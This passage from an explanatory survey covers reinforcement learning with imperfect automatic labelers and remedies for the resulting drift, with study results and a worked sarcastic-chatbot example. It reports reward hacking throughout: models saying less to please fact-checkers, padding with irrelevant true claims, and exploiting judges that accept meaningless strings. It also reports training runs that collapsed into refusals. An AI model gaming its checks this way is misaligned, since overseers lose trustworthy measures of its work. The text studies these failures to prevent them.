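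The two rewards without a relevance term both meet the test, because the fact-checker's score improved while a separate judge found the answers worse. With a relevance term, the model improved on both measures. That result is somewhat less independent, because the relevance reward also came from a language model that compared each answer with a reference model's. Chen and colleagues note that they had no human validation because it would have cost too much.

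They also trained a version with DPO on the model's own failures. From ten answers to the same prompt, they paired a well-supported one with a poorly supported one of similar length, because the model might otherwise have learned that shorter answers are better. The share of supported claims rose to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred this model's answers only 37.8% of the time, so matching the lengths did not keep the answers from getting worse in other ways.

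In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the same Llama model with each of five published methods and found no substantial improvement from any of them. FAITH most clearly led the model to say less. Biographies written after FAITH training contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, yet they had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4% against 35.1%. Amatya and colleagues attribute the shorter output to FAITH's very short training answers and to a reward that accepts fragments of the correct answer.

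Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right averages 3p − 1 points per attempt, so declining scores higher when p is below two thirds. Some declining is intended, since a model should admit when it doesn't know. But in the reproduction, every run that used the published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of fine-tuning collapsed into refusals. A run with other settings ended with a refusal rate of 0.2%, so the reward alone didn't determine the outcome.

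The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method showed only one small significant gain. It used a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence against the published result. Amatya and colleagues also found that answers with more true but irrelevant claims earned a higher reward, which they call reward hacking. Their figures give little sign that training increased these claims. The untrained model wrote about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, and the trained model wrote 1.1. On general instructions, the number rose from 4.0 to 4.4.

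Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim for which the search finds no evidence gets the same label as a false one. A model trained on these labels might therefore learn to avoid obscure facts, and this would not be apparent from the share or number of supported claims.

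Other recent rewards also try to discourage models from saying less. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes reward terms for detail and relevance as a way to prevent overly short answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines an answer's truthfulness with its coverage of a checklist of relevant facts. The reward in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence of a model's reasoning on whether the evidence entails it, then averages the scores. A model could maximize this average with one safe sentence, but a separate reward for a correct final answer makes that a poor strategy.

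### Entailment rewards for summaries

*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a 2018 summarization system that already used entailment as a reward. The most thorough human evaluation comes from Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained a model to summarize BBC news articles in one sentence. Its reward was a classifier's log-probability that the article entailed the summary, so adding claims the article neither supported nor contradicted lowered the reward. A second term penalized the model for moving away from its starting point.

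Three people rated each summary of 100 articles.

| | Starting model | Strong penalty for moving away | Weak penalty for moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
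| Average length (words and punctuation) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The classifier overstated how faithful the summaries were by more than 35 percentage points, partly because the raters had to answer no for even a slight deviation. But its estimate of the improvement was close to the raters', at 31 points compared with 29. Using the same classifier to remove unsupported summaries from the training data, without reinforcement learning, raised the human rating only to 31.3%.

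To some extent, the model did satisfy the support checker in the easy ways. With the weak penalty, its summaries were 18% shorter and shared more words with the article. But the raters found that they captured the important points more often, so the model seems to have dropped mainly unsupported details. The average copied stretch was only about one word long, so the model was not copying whole phrases.

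By the test, the classifier did not replace the intended standard in this experiment, because the human ratings rose along with its score. The ratings were still rising at the weaker of the two penalties, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model could move before the ratings stopped rising. The task may also have helped, because a one-sentence summary of a given article leaves much less room for filler or a change of subject than an open-ended answer does.

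## Can correcting or retraining the labeler prevent the drift?

Correcting the labeler can prevent much of the drift if the corrections come from a source that doesn't share its errors, which could be people, a trusted program or a second checker with different weaknesses. Remedies that only reuse the labeler's verdicts, for example by rescaling them, mostly deal with random errors, which usually do the least harm. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that handles every kind of error, and researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind.

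### Retraining the labeler on the model's new outputs

A labeler trained only once, like the classifier in CRINGE, has to judge outputs that look less and less like its training data. Developers can instead collect new labels and retrain the labeler each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how well this works over four rounds. It measured overoptimization, where the labeler's scores for a model keep rising while the model's real quality falls.

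Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people. The labeler was a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main runs, and the chatbot had 410 million. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest chatbot wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The large reward model picked the better answer in each pair.
3. A new small reward model learned from these choices.
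4. The chatbot trained on the small model's scores for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the large model's scores rose, then fell below zero as the chatbot moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the scores in the better versions stayed above zero even at that distance. The small reward model also came to agree more closely with the large one. In most versions the gains flattened after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimization after four.

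Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using labels from earlier rounds. Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 pairs, or on 1,000 pairs sampled from all rounds, worked less well but still much better than stopping after one round. The first method gave the reward model four times as many pairs by the end, which would probably help even if none of them were new. But the other two methods also improved with the number fixed at 1,000, so labels on newer outputs must have contributed.

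The chatbot's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most robust option. Continuing from the previous round's chatbot was the worst, because a badly overoptimized chatbot rarely recovered, even with a better labeler. With this method, the large model's average score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the chatbot's answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model still sometimes writes, so a correction may come too late. Averaging the parameters of old and new chatbots helped, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

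These results depend on where the new labels came from, because retraining corrects an error only if the source of the new labels doesn't make the same error. The large reward model could not be wrong in this experiment, because its scores defined the standard. If the developers of the rude chatbot had the old classifier label 1,000 new replies, it would accept the sarcastic ones again, and a new classifier trained on those labels would learn to accept them too.

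Trusted labels sometimes take almost no effort to get. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who searched for short, meaningless strings that AI judges wrongly accept as answers, then retrained the judges to reject them. The average number of wrong acceptances in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed before did so again. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

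### Rechecking the labeler's verdicts

Developers can also leave the labeler as it is and correct some of its verdicts. For false alarms, rechecking the rejected answers may be enough. In the *TinyV* audit mentioned earlier, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of rejected math answers were correct. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck every answer that the rule-based checker rejected. This added only 6% to the computation needed for training.

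| Accuracy after training | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with recheck | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-check answers | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain came from the first test, which the researchers built from answers that are hard to check automatically. On the other three, the average gain was 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. Those three may understate the benefit because they were also scored by the rule-based checker, and training with the recheck puts less pressure on a model to write its answers in the form the rules accept.

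Rechecking only rejected answers can't find misses, which are wrong answers that the first checker accepted. It can add misses if the second checker accepts a wrong answer that the first had rejected. Xu, Li and colleagues trained TinyV on labels from two larger models. They reviewed 200 of the answers that those models had relabeled as correct, and 199 were correct. This supports the training labels, but Gupta and Joshi note that Xu, Li and colleagues don't report how often TinyV itself accepts wrong answers.

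For the rude chatbot, such a recheck would clear the remark about whiskey but would not catch the sarcasm. It would still help against sarcasm indirectly, because false alarms on polite replies let sarcasm grow relative to politeness in the imitation example.

To find misses, people also have to check some of the accepted outputs. In round 2 of the worked example, the labeler flags 59 of 1,000 replies and accepts 941. Rechecking all 59 finds 48 false alarms but none of the 30 sarcastic replies, which were all accepted. A random sample of 100 accepted replies has a 96% chance of containing at least one sarcastic reply.

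Checking accepted outputs helps most when the labeler's misses are concentrated in certain tasks. In the study of leaky program tests, an audit of 16 programs per task predicted which tasks' tests would accept wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrong acceptances.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested full relabeling on 600 training questions that ask for a database query. One researcher proposed corrections to the reference answers and another verified them; 62% of the answers needed correcting. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected answers than after training on the originals. Because the original data had so many errors, these gains are probably near the upper end of what relabeling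 can achieve.

### Using a trusted check on some training steps

If no one can repair the labeler, developers may still be able to replace it some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the faulty arithmetic checkers described earlier, using a perfect checker on a fixed share of training steps. When the faulty checker had made accuracy level off too early, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When accuracy had collapsed, the same share only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the perfect checker on half the steps.

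The runs had up to 500 steps with 256 answers each, so using trusted labels on one step in ten takes up to 12,800 labels, and using them on every second step takes up to 64,000. A program that does arithmetic can supply these for almost nothing, but human raters would be very expensive.

In most cases, the models kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted nearly everything, so the models learned only from the trusted steps.

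This outcome was possible because a word like "Certainly" can precede a correct sum, but a sarcastic insult can't also be polite, so a trusted check would penalize the sarcasm itself. In the worked example, once the insults are gone, sarcasm outscores politeness by only 0.05 on an ordinary step, while a trusted step favors politeness by 1. By this rough calculation, one trusted step in 20 would make sarcasm rarer. If the labeler scored the bad replies it misjudges above good ones by a wider margin, trusted checks would need to be more frequent.

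Which problems are checked also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a model trained on its own majority-vote answers. In that study, supplying true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Some methods leave every verdict in place and adjust the reward for how often the labeler errs. If misses and false alarms strike at random, the adjusted reward is

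(reward − miss rate) / J

where J is again 1 minus both error rates. The chatbot's labeler starts with a miss rate of 10% and a J of 0.85. An accepted reply then gets (1 − 0.10)/0.85 = 1.06, and a rejected one gets −0.12. Good replies average exactly 1 this way and bad ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect labeler.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies such a correction to GRPO, a widely used form of the recipe that compares several replies to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi first flipped rewards at random with fixed, known probabilities, and the correction recovered the lost performance. They then used real reward models, whose error rates they had to estimate from labeled examples, and report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

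The correction can't help with a blind spot. A sarcastic reply and a polite one both get 1.06, so training doesn't favor the polite one any more than before. Egashira and colleagues say that another correction of this kind effectively changes the learning rate, the size of each training step. The error rates also go out of date. By round 2, the chatbot's labeler misses 74% of bad replies, not 10%.

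Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems where half of the answer keys were wrong answers that the model itself had written. They tried five modified training algorithms, including one that corrects for noise and was given the true error rates. None improved on ordinary training by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training with correct keys. The noise correction also brought no consistent improvement on the database questions.

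A wrong key drawn from the model's own mistakes is easy for the model to match. When every key was wrong in this way, the model's rewards were 149% higher on average than with correct keys. An average error rate doesn't describe such a labeler well because its errors are concentrated on certain questions, which the correction treats the same as the rest. When a key contains the model's most common mistake, most of the rewards on that question go to that mistake, but every verdict on the next question may be right.

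### Combining several labelers

Using several labelers can correct an error that only one of them makes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They scored each answer by the average of the five models' scores, by the lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

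When the system picked the highest-scoring of many answers, using the lowest score from several reward models or penalizing disagreement among them removed overoptimization almost completely. In reinforcement learning, these methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance. This was a favorable test for ensembles, because random label errors are likely to mislead each reward model in a different way.

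*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and looked for particular faults in the results. Ensembles helped here too, most when their members were pretrained separately. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In one summarization test, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by such an ensemble higher than the starting model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

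But the reward models in an ensemble also shared some faults. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual support became shorter and dropped numbers; support checkers encourage models to say less elsewhere too. A penalty for disagreement between the reward models has no effect in these cases, because their scores agree.

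In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging more reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. The independent error shrinks with the square root of the number of reward models, so going from five to 20 halves it. As more are added, the model trained on their average approaches the one that the shared bias favors.

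Their analysis also shows why a modest shared error can matter a great deal. The ideal solution to the training problem multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then rescales the results to sum to one. If every member overrates sarcasm by 0.3, the odds of sarcasm rise by a factor of 1.35 when λ is 1 and 20 when λ is 0.1. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits useful learning.

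Using different language models as judges doesn't guarantee independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges were correlated and found an average of 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. In about half of the errors on those items, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. A chatbot trained on this panel's verdicts would learn from mistaken findings of contradiction that no judge disputed.

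Gupta and Joshi report that better ways of combining these votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. No one in their survey had yet tested such methods in reinforcement learning.

### Keeping human-checked negatives in the training data

Developers could also keep a fixed set of human-checked bad replies in the training data for every round. None of the ten families of remedies that Gupta and Joshi list does this, but their survey covers reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, so someone may have tested the idea in another setting. None of the experiments described so far tested it. CRINGE kept its original human-labeled examples throughout, but Adolphs and colleagues did not run a version without them.

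The CRINGE loss gives some reason to expect that sarcastic examples in the static set would prevent the drift. The loss penalizes a bad token more strongly when the model gives it a higher probability, so these examples would have little effect until sarcasm began to spread, and would then counteract it. Ferbach and colleagues' result that a fixed share of reference data limits how far a model can drift also supports this, though it concerns examples to imitate rather than examples to avoid.

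The static set would protect only against failures its writers had thought of. It might also fail if the chatbot used sarcastic phrases unlike those in the set, since the labeler would accept them and the next round would train the chatbot to repeat them. Researchers could test the remedy by running two loops with the same flawed labeler for ten rounds, one with the static set and one without, and having people count the sarcastic replies in each.

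### Measuring whether a remedy works

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the labeler's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with a trusted score beside the training reward. For the chatbot, an audit of this kind could have five steps:

1. Collect the current chatbot's replies to new prompts that resemble real use.
2. Run the labeler and separate the flagged replies from the accepted ones.
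3. Draw a random sample from each pile, and have people label it without seeing the labeler's verdicts.
4. Estimate precision from the flagged sample, and recall from both samples together.
5. Count each kind of miss separately.

Suppose the chatbot from round 2 writes 10,000 replies, and the labeler flags 588 and accepts the other 9,412. People check 200 flagged replies and find that 37 are bad, so precision is about 18%, and the labeler caught about 109 bad replies in total. They also check 500 accepted replies and find 16 bad ones, which suggests the labeler missed about 301. Recall is then 109/(109 + 301), or 27%. Sampling error in the accepted replies alone means true recall could plausibly be from 18% to 37%, but even the top of that range is far below the 90% measured before training.

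The audit measures the labeler, so developers also need an independent check on the chatbot. An evaluator trained on the same data as the labeler is a poor choice. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their models with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a language model that had not seen those preferences. The language model detected more cases where further training had made the outputs worse. Human ratings are safer, if the raters' instructions cover the suspected blind spot. The check should also include ordinary harmless conversations, to test whether the chatbot has stopped saying acceptable things.

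Finding the labeler's rare misses requires large samples. If a share q of accepted replies is bad, the chance that a random sample of n accepted replies contains no bad ones is (1 − q)^n. Reducing that chance to 5% requires n ≈ 3/q.

| Share of accepted replies that are bad | Replies to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Zhu and Kang found none in the last 100 verdicts they checked by hand, and concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most 3%. For a chatbot with millions of users, a 3% error rate could still mean many insults.

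Showing that a kind of miss has become more common takes more work than showing that it exists. People would have to check about 2,300 accepted replies in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Developers can reduce this number by using prompts, such as complaints and insults, that provoke the suspected failure more often, but the estimate then applies only to prompts of that kind.
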